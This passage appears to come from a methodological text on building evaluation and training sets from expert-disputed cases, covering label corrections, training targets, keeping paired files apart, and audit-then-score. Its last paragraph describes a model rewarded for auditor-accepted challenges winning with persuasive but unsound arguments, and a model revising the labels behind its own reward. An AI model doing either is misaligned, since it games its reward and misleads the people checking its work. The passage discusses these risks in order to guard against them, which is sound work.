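If the makers of an evaluation set record the wrong status, they can correct it and score the stored answers again. But correcting the record does not change a model already trained on it. A model rewarded for saying "yes" about the nurse may apply the 15-minute rule to other files. Developers who train on these records should therefore log which version of each one they used, so they know which models to test again when a status changes.

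Evaluation and training also need different targets. Evaluators can score how well a system predicts the experts' votes, but developers who reward a model for giving the majority's answer as its verdict teach it to treat popularity as correctness. For the nurse's file, a better training target is what the experts agree on, namely the usual verdict under each standard and the fact that the standards conflict. For a file with missing evidence, the target can be to name what is missing. Developers could leave out files when nobody understands why the experts disagree, since there is no agreed behaviour to reward. They should also include similar files that experts can decide, for the same reason that a test needs them. These are all proposals, which developers could test by comparing models trained with and without such files.

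Developers can use a case for training or evaluation, but not both, and they have to keep paired files in the same set. If a model trains on file 47B, which is paired with file 47, its answer to file 47 no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar dispute.

Audit-then-score is also riskier in training, because a model rewarded whenever an auditor accepts its challenge benefits from any persuasive argument, sound or not. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study sometimes gave up correct answers even though nobody had trained the fact-checker to persuade them. Developers could measure how often auditors do this by giving them some challenges known to be false. They should not let a model revise the labels that determine its own reward.
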